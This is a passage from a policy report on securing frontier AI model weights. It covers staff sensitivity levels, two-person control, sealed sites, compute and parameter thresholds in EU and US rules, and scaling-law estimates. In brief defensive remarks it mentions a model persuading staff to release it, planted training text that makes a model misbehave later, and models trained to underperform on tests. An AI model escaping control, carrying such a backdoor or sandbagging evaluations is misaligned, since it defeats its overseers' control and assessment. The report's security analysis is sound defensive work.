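The draft sorts jobs into five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Staff at the first two levels sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring. Staff at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at SenL-4 must also give notice of travel. SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after a person leaves the company. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

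Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops someone from following a colleague in. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. The company can enforce this cryptographically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

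Dual authorisation is one of the easiest government practices to borrow because it requires no legal powers. Its main benefit is that a spy, or a model trying to persuade someone to release it, has to win over two people. The Task Force considers it especially important for companies because they cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can.

### Clearances that companies cannot grant

The US personnel office defines vetting as a check on people who work for the government or on its behalf, according to a RAND guide to the process. An AI company can't put its staff through this vetting without a suitable government contract.

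The draft substitutes a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for US clearances fill in. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. For the top two levels, it also interviews applicants and their referees. It cannot search intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has recruited the applicant. The Task Force accepts that private vetting is inherently limited, and that companies may need government involvement to withstand the attackers SL5 is meant to stop.

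The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working copy of a later version of this control, describes two possible paths. The first is a formal partnership that uses the government's powers to investigate and approve people, which would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The second uses the five Sensitivity Levels, which a company could run by itself, though information from the government would help greatly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would work on personnel security alongside hardware, software and facilities.

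Even with access to government vetting, companies would have two problems. Thiergart said that US clearances took too long for the AI industry, and that a very high proportion of its technical staff, including some whom companies could not replace, were not US citizens. These were informal impressions from dealing with the companies, but the United States generally grants clearances only to its citizens, so even a much smaller share of foreign staff would cause difficulties.

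Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict some insights at ISL5 to people within a single national clearance system, with no routine sharing with foreign nationals. A company that followed this rule would have to exclude some of its researchers from its most important work. Some of them might leave for foreign competitors, taking what they already knew.

The government does let some foreigners work in its classified facilities. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) has a chapter on spaces in US SCIFs for "Second Party" staff, who come from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They hold clearances from their own governments, so the arrangement offers little help with screening an engineer from India or China. The Task Force lists equivalent screening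 for non-citizens among its open questions. It also asks whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it wants.

The government accredits its own SCIFs, but under the draft a company's chief security officer or site security manager would certify the company's Red Zones. The Task Force asks whether this would give meaningful assurance. It probably would not give much, because an officer whose employer has spent heavily on a building and needs to start a training run will be under pressure to approve the building. An outside inspector could remove that conflict of interest without requiring security clearances for the entire workforce.

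### Training and serving customers from a sealed site

A developer may want to spread one large training run over several data centres, since a single site may not have enough power or chips. The draft makes this hard because each Weight Enclave must be in one facility and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer too large for the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

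Training across sites usually requires machines to repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model's weights. A cap on data transfer low enough to prevent theft of the weights would therefore also prevent the training. Methods that exchange updates less often would help, but somebody might still have to carry the updates between buildings. The Task Force calls distributed training a key open question. Until someone answers it, a company that follows the draft would need one site large enough for its biggest protected training run.

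Researchers can be more spread out than the machines. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Under the draft, a company could build Red Zones in several cities and link them through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Engineers could then work near home, but still in windowless rooms without their phones.

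Selling access to a model is harder. The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 Network, so customers on the internet cannot query a model inside it. RAND made an exception for copies that serve users, but a thief would then target those copies, and sealing the others would do little to protect the model. Thiergart listed whether companies could keep serving models at all under SL5 as an open research problem. MATS, a research training programme, describes the Task Force's aim as SL5 for companies' core internal operations, which suggests a more limited use.

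A company might therefore keep its strongest model in the sealed network for its own research and sell a weaker one from outside. A rule that assigns a model to SL5 would then also determine whether the company could sell that model. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to argue for a lower level, so it matters who assigns the level.

An air gap reduces the risk of tampered training data less than the risk of theft, because even a sealed network has to take in data. Someone could plant text in that data that makes a model misbehave later. The draft requires staff to hold all outside data in a separate area until automated screening approves it, and people must review at least a sample of what the screening rejects. But the Task Force acknowledges that existing defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that reliable detection is still an open research problem.

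The AI chips the draft calls for may also take years. They must keep their memory closed to the computer hosting them, verify their own software and resist tampering. Manufacturers must design these features in before production, and the Task Force does not know whether suitable chips will be available in time. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

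### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The American programme to build an atomic bomb is the best-known test of compartments in a large research effort. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what the job required. Germany and Japan seem to have learned nothing useful about the bomb.

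Security at Los Alamos failed to stop Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet Fuchs because he came with the British mission. David Greenglass, a machinist at the laboratory, passed on rough sketches of one component.

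Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the Manhattan Project. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves that the scientists needed to discuss one another's work, and held a regular colloquium for them. Fuchs knew much more than Greenglass and gave away much more. Stricter compartments might have reduced what Fuchs could learn, but they would not have kept him from the plutonium design, which was part of his job.

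The same reasoning applies to an AI company's know-how. Dividing a hundred research insights among ten compartments could limit one spy to stealing about ten. Compartments can also reduce the number of people able to reach the model's weights, but they cannot make theft of the weights less damaging. Two-person approval and limits on outgoing data matter more for protecting weights.

In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described how secrecy nearly caused an accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. Workers there did not know that storing too much enriched uranium together could start a chain reaction, and the army did not want them told. Another physicist noticed the danger on a visit, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it. The plant's engineers then redesigned their procedures.

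Feynman also supervised a group of young technicians who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for. They had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months and worked out better methods. Feynman told the story decades later, and changes in the way the group ran its machines account for part of the improvement, so the ninefold increase in speed doesn't show how much secrecy slows work in general. But even a much smaller effect would be too large for an AI company to ignore. Thiergart thought that the extreme compartments typical of US government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be workable for AI companies.

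### Over-classification

Official inquiries have found that governments tend to keep too much secret. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged agencies to classify too much information and withhold too much from each other. It recommended replacing the culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". CIA officers had known since early 2000 that one of the future hijackers held a US visa, but the FBI did not begin looking for him until late August 2001.

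The commission traced part of the problem to incentives. Officials risk punishment for sharing too much but usually risk nothing for sharing too little. An AI company would have the same bias toward secrecy, and a commercial motive for it.

Classified information also accumulates, and the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* reports that a new national centre had to clear a backlog of more than 400 million pages awaiting declassification. Under the executive order, information usually stays secret for ten years if the official classifying it cannot set an earlier date, and for up to 25 if its sensitivity requires it. Ten years would be far too long for most AI research because developers replace their methods quickly. A company could set its labels to expire after a year or two unless somebody renewed them.

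### Who gets to see the whole risk?

Anthropic has already had to choose between compartmentalizing information and sharing it openly with staff. It publishes redacted versions of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Until July 2026, it promised to share the full text with all staff who held its regular internal clearance. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to sharing the full text with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with the rest of the regular-clearance staff.

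Anthropic explained that some information could be both important to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need tighter compartments, especially as the company grew. The risk analyst's report in the worked example raises the same problem. Some limit is reasonable, though two hundred readers is still a large number for secret work.

The readers of the full report also serve as a check. Anthropic expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusions. The minimum is fixed at 200 readers, so it will cover a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. The policy also has no rule about who those readers should be. Two hundred people from many teams, including some with no part in releasing the model, would be a much better check than 200 managers and their deputies.

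Outside review is a second check, but Anthropic must obtain it only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their opinion of both the analysis and the redactions. They are not allowed to reveal confidential details such as a model's size or design.

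The July version also clarifies that different reviewers may read different sections, as long as every section has at least one reader. This limits what any one reviewer could leak, but reviewers may miss a danger that is visible only when sections are read together. For example, one reviewer might learn that a model gives strong help with biological weapons, and another that the protection of its weights has a serious gap. Neither would know that a thief could use the gap to steal that model. At least one outside reviewer should read the entire report, even if this means choosing someone who can pass stricter vetting.

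Executive Order 13526 has useful rules against the misuse of secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of the law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Each decision must identify the official who made it and give a reason. People with access are expected to challenge labels they think are wrong. They are protected from retaliation and can appeal to a panel outside their agency.

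Anthropic has adopted some comparable measures. It discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But it also permits redactions to protect trade secrets. That is a legitimate interest, but readers of the public report may not be able to tell whether a passage was removed for security or for commercial reasons. A containment standard could require companies to label security and commercial redactions separately and let an outside panel hear challenges to either. Companies could do this now without government clearances or shielded buildings.

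## Can training compute decide the level?

Some of the protections at SL4 and SL5 take years to build, and a thief can copy a model's weights while the model is still in training. A developer therefore has to choose a security level before it has a finished model to test. Training compute is one of the few things the developer knows about the model by then. Several laws on advanced AI already use training compute as a trigger, so there is some experience of how well it works.

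### How to count training compute

For a typical language model, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. N is usually the full parameter count, although some models use only part of their parameters at a time.

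The EU's AI Act draws a line at 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Two models trained on the same data can fall on either side of it:

- 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the line.
- 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the line.

The smaller model would also cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

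The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers either use this formula or multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would perform 10^25 FLOP in just over 23 days. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, which is enough unless the model is close to the threshold.

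Deciding which operations should count is harder. The Commission includes nearly everything that adds to the model's abilities, such as fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The developer may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one.

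Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance apply to pre-training, and that developers fine-tune models too often to recount each time. Fine-tuning also added little compute, usually about 1% of the pre-training amount and at most 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

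That last argument is weaker now because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pre-training.

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model has it produce 7 trillion tokens of attempts and trains it on all of them. Producing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so this adds 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the Commission treats the attempts like synthetic data, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold. By Heim and Koessler's count, the total stays at 6.3 × 10^24. A containment standard that uses compute has to specify which count applies, and the Commission's broader one now seems the better choice.

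### Why regulators chose compute

Heim and Koessler's main argument for compute is that it roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) falls as its training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.

Another practical advantage of compute is that developers know it in advance, because a large training run costs too much to start without a plan. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold that high exempts most universities and small companies. Under the EU rules, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold,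 which can be before training begins. A containment standard could require the stricter security to be in place by the time training starts.

Training compute is also hard to fake. A company can train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it less capable, but using less training compute with the same methods produces a worse model. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or the data.

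This outside check has gaps. A company that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, has no outside provider to vouch for it. Hooker (2024) warned in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that it may be impossible to trace a training run spread over machines with many different owners. Hyperdimensional's opinion piece *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes a similar objection. For now, whether a large run can be kept secret probably depends more on who owns the chips than on how widely they are spread.

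### What the laws require above the line

Five sets of rules have used a training-compute threshold for advanced models. Of those that remain, only the EU's makes security itself a legal duty.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Status in December 2026 | What it requires on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure |
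| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a plan, including how they secure unreleased weights, and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports on whatever measures the company had taken |
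| US export rule on model weights | 10^26 | Withdrawn in May 2025 before companies had to comply | A licence to send weights abroad, and security conditions for approved foreign data centres |

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, but the threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A model above the threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it.

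A developer can contest the presumption, for instance with test results, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out its duties while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless. The same rule makes sense for containment, because good security doesn't change what a thief could do with a stolen model.

The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining it. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and to take into account the model's current and expected capabilities. They also agree to measures such as keeping a register of every place the weights are stored, encrypting the weights and screening staff. A model is exempt from these measures if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can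 download. Training compute therefore brings a model under the EU rules, but the level of protection required depends on the attackers and the model's capabilities.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only a harmonised European standard would give developers a legal presumption that they comply, and the Commission has not yet requested one for general-purpose models.

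The Commission can now enforce the duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The duties may also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). That matters for containment because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

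California's law requires a plan only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer writes its own plan, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if the developer breaks it. Following a weak plan would therefore satisfy the law better than breaking a strong one. The law counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the initial training run.

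The two withdrawn American rules used the same compute threshold but imposed different requirements. The executive order did not require companies to secure their weights, although Heim and Koessler thought that having to report on security would push companies to improve it. The export rule was closer to containment because it would have restricted where weights could go, but it covered only models whose weights were not public.

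Each of these rules sets one threshold for general-purpose models and one set of duties for models above it. None of them uses compute to sort models into several security levels.

### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so the capability that corresponds to a fixed line rises over time. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take a twenty-seventh of that after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A model with that capability could then fall below both the American and the European lines.

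A threefold improvement per year is close to the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier for language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave eight months as their central estimate, with a range of 5 to 14 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses an older figure of 16 months from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition.

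*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a total gain of about 3,360 times, while Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated 22,000 times over ten years. The table converts each figure to a yearly rate and applies it to the same 10^26 capability.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end (5 months) | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |
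| Ho and colleagues, central (8 months) | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (3,360 times in ten years) | 2.3 times | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end (14 months) | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Hernandez and Brown (16 months) | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10^25 |

After only three years, the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about 30. The language estimates mostly describe how well models predict text after pre-training and leave out much of the benefit of reinforcement learning and better tools. The compute needed for a dangerous ability may therefore be falling faster than the central figures indicate.

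The gains from better methods also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that ten years of better methods may have made runs of 10^16 FLOP, tiny by current standards, only 20 times more efficient. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. If progress comes in such jumps, a standard that lowered its compute threshold by a fixed percentage each year would lower it too fast in most years and leave it far too high after a breakthrough.

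*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates progress from models' scores on capability tests. It considers both how much less compute a given score requires over time and how much higher a score the same compute can achieve. But its data do not cover a wide enough range of compute to show whether the rate of progress depends on scale. A regulator would need to know this before applying one rate to every compute threshold.

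Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A fixed compute threshold can therefore include more and more models that are no longer remarkable, while missing efficient models that can do what only the largest could when legislators set it.

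Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient training gives reasons to move the compute threshold in both directions. Lowering it would keep it matched to the same capability. But start-ups and universities can also train powerful models as efficiency improves, which is a reason to raise the threshold and spare them the burden. For containment, the first reason should carry more weight, because a model stolen from a small company is as dangerous as the same model stolen from a large one.

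### Effective compute

One response is to adjust training compute for better methods. The adjusted figure, called effective compute, is the amount that an older reference method would have needed to reach the same performance. If a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train, and its methods are ten times as efficient as the reference, its effective compute is 10^26 FLOP.

The efficiency figure depends on how performance is measured. Loss changes smoothly as compute increases, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Scores on practical tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but they can jump suddenly, and they vary with the prompts and with how much further training the model has had. So two developers could report very different effective compute for equally dangerous models.

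Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet. Unlike plain compute, it is uncertain until the model is trained, and an outsider might need to see the developer's secret methods to check it. They thought it more useful inside companies, for example to decide when to test a model again.

### Compute spent after pre-training

Two models with the same pre-training can differ greatly in capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its V3 model solved 39% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. R1, which it made by training the same base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning, solved 80%. Pre-training the base model used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens), a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

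Models like R1 also do better because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This uses inference compute, the computing power used when people run a model. Other methods have the model produce many answers and pick the best, or give it long documents and search tools. None of these methods adds to the model's training compute.

Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With such improvements, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would perform like one trained with between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. They suggested that regulators allow for future improvements by setting the compute threshold about ten times lower. They did not expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations of growth in training compute, partly because some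 of the methods work better on larger models. The case of R1 does not refute that expectation, but it suggests that a factor of ten is a modest allowance.

Inference compute is a particular problem for containment because whoever runs the model decides how much to use. A state that stole the weights and had a large data centre could get more capability from them than the developer's ordinary customers do, and perhaps more than the developer did in its own tests. A criminal with a few rented chips would get less, even though the model's training compute is the same.

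A thief could also fine-tune the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, so it would hardly change the model's total training compute even if it were counted.

### Hooker's criticism

Hooker, a computer scientist, thought that compute thresholds as governments had written them were shortsighted and likely to fail. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. To justify a threshold, a government would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have been poor at that. Scaling laws predict loss well and some practical skills, such as writing code, fairly well, but other skills improve erratically, and many scaling studies used fewer than 100 models.

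She also pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in about two years.

These comparisons use parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but about a fifth of its compute. Her point still holds, but less strongly. Both models were also well below either legal threshold, so the example is little evidence about whether the most capable models are the ones above it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece, argues that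 frontier language models have consistently been those with the most compute.

Biology gives her better evidence. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure about compute thresholds in biology. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. A containment standard with only a general compute threshold would miss almost all of these tools.

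Hooker proposed replacing the fixed compute threshold with a relative one. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combined compute with other measures of risk, including tests for specific dangers. The threshold would then adjust automatically, much as the EU's poverty line moves with median income.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of compute thresholds. They agreed that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, since compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. They therefore argued that compute should only select models for closer examination, and that tests of a model's abilities should then decide which protections it needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes the thresholds as a way to preselect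 models for testing, reporting and incident monitoring.

As an exception, they would let a regulator require some precautions, including security, based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which proposes tiers for deciding who may use a model, Toh and Jain (2026) wrote that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". Under either approach, a large training run is a reason to start with strong security, but a small one does not prove that weak security is enough.

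Testing can exempt harmless models above the compute threshold, which answers the complaint that the threshold burdens them, but Hooker's worry about dangerous models below it remains. If only models above the threshold are tested, nobody will discover the dangerous ones below it, and their weights will get only ordinary protection. The EU can designate such a model, but only after someone notices that it is dangerous.

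Hooker's relative threshold would help regulators decide where to spend their time, but it is a poor way to set a security level. A model that could help a terrorist build a weapon this year will still be able to next year, even if better models have pushed it out of the top tenth. The EU's definition has a similar weakness, because the Commission measures "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models of the day. As the code of practice recognises, guarding an older model becomes less useful once equally capable weights are free to download. The release of a stronger model by the same developer does not, by itself, reduce the need to guard the older one.

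The alternative is to set the first compute threshold low and make the first check cheap. On the fastest estimate in the table, a threshold meant to catch the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would have to fall to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP within three years. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of that size costs about half a million dollars, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. These developers could run a short set of standard tests, but could not build an isolated network for every model they train.

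## Can parameter count or training data decide the level?

Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data it learns from, so a containment standard could use either number by itself. A developer can plan both before training starts. But a developer can also make up for a smaller model with more data, or for less data with a larger model, so each number alone is a poor guide to ability.

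### Parameters, data and prediction error

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the equation

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

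DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data penalty by about 18%. The table applies the equation to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and two hypothetical ones.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
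| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Hypothetical | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.17 | 0.08 | 1.95 |
| Hypothetical | 1 billion | 15 trillion | 0.35 | 0.08 | 2.13 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but a lower predicted loss, and it did better in DeepMind's tests, scoring 67.5% on a broad academic exam against Gopher's 60%. The two hypothetical models have the same amount of data, but the smaller one is clearly worse.

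The last two rows go far beyond the data DeepMind used, and a later reanalysis by other researchers produced different constants. With those constants, Gopher is slightly ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model, so small differences in the table mean little. Even so, Gopher has at best a slight advantage despite having 35 times as many parameters.

### How fast the necessary size shrinks

As methods improve and data gets cleaner, models need fewer parameters to reach a given ability. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how fast this number falls in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by its actual parameter count. A 5-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 10-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

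To build the reference scale, the researchers trained small models with up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a version of the scaling law without the constant E. They then used larger open models to convert loss into test scores. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

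At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score would fall about twelvefold in a year, for example from 100 billion to 8 billion. A parameter threshold would then go out of date much faster than a compute threshold, since the central estimate was that the compute needed halves every eight months. But Xiao and colleagues warn that the parameter rate depends on which tests and reference models are used.

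Later work shows how much the choice of test matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many about obscure places and researchers, that a model could not answer by reasoning. If the densing law applied to such facts, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month across 100 open models. It rose by about 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that better training can fit reasoning into fewer parameters, but a model still has to store each fact. Earlier research estimates that models can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

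*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in data on thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. It estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size would exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose over the period from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies more on knowledge.

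Some dangerous abilities will therefore fit into small models sooner than others. Finding flaws in software probably depends more on reasoning, while guiding a novice through work with a pathogen depends more on factual knowledge. Even for pathogen work, a low parameter count is little reassurance, because a model with a search tool can look facts up.

### Distillation and quantisation

A developer can also make a smaller model from a large one by training a small model on the large model's outputs (distillation) or by deleting the less useful parts of the network (pruning). Xiao and colleagues found that both methods usually produced models with a lower density than the originals, meaning that they lost more ability than their smaller size alone would explain.

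Distillation of reasoning has worked better since then. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. The EU's compute total leaves out the larger model's training, so neither compute nor parameter count would show where the smaller model got its ability.

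Quantisation keeps the number of parameters the same but stores each one less precisely. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits. Storing them at 8 bits usually reduces ability only slightly, and 4 bits is often good enough for practical use. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b with most of its about 117 billion parameters stored at just over 4 bits each, so that it would run on a single chip with 80 GB of memory. Quantisation makes a model's file much easier to steal, but it doesn't change whether the model meets a parameter threshold.

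### Total and active parameters

Many recent models have two parameter counts, total and active, because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the network in such a model is divided into blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The total count includes all the model's parameters, while the active count includes only those that process a given token.

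Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, uses about 32 billion of them per token, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The compute formula uses the active parameter count, so training took roughly 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP. If every parameter were active, the total would be about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the line.

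A rule that refers only to "parameters" would let this developer report either 32 billion active parameters or 1 trillion total parameters. The total is the better choice for containment because it determines the size of the file a thief would have to take. It is also more closely related to how much the model knows. Li found that, among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual knowledge and active parameters for 41%.

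An inspector could also use the relationship between size and knowledge to check a developer's claim about a model's size, since companies with closed models rarely disclose parameter counts. Li estimates a model's size from its answers to the factual questions, after calibrating the method on 93 open models of known size. The estimate has a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction. The method can expose a developer who greatly understates a model's size, but a model that refuses many questions will look smaller than it is, so a developer could probably defeat the check deliberately.

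### Parameters and data in the EU's Annex XIII

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to consider the criteria in Annex XIII when it decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. The first two criteria are the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens. The others are training compute, the types of input and output, results on benchmarks, the model's reach among businesses, and its number of registered users.

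The annex sets no threshold for parameters or tokens and no weighting among the criteria. But under the Act's recitals, a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data counts as having significant generality. This helps identify a general-purpose model but does not show that the model is dangerous.

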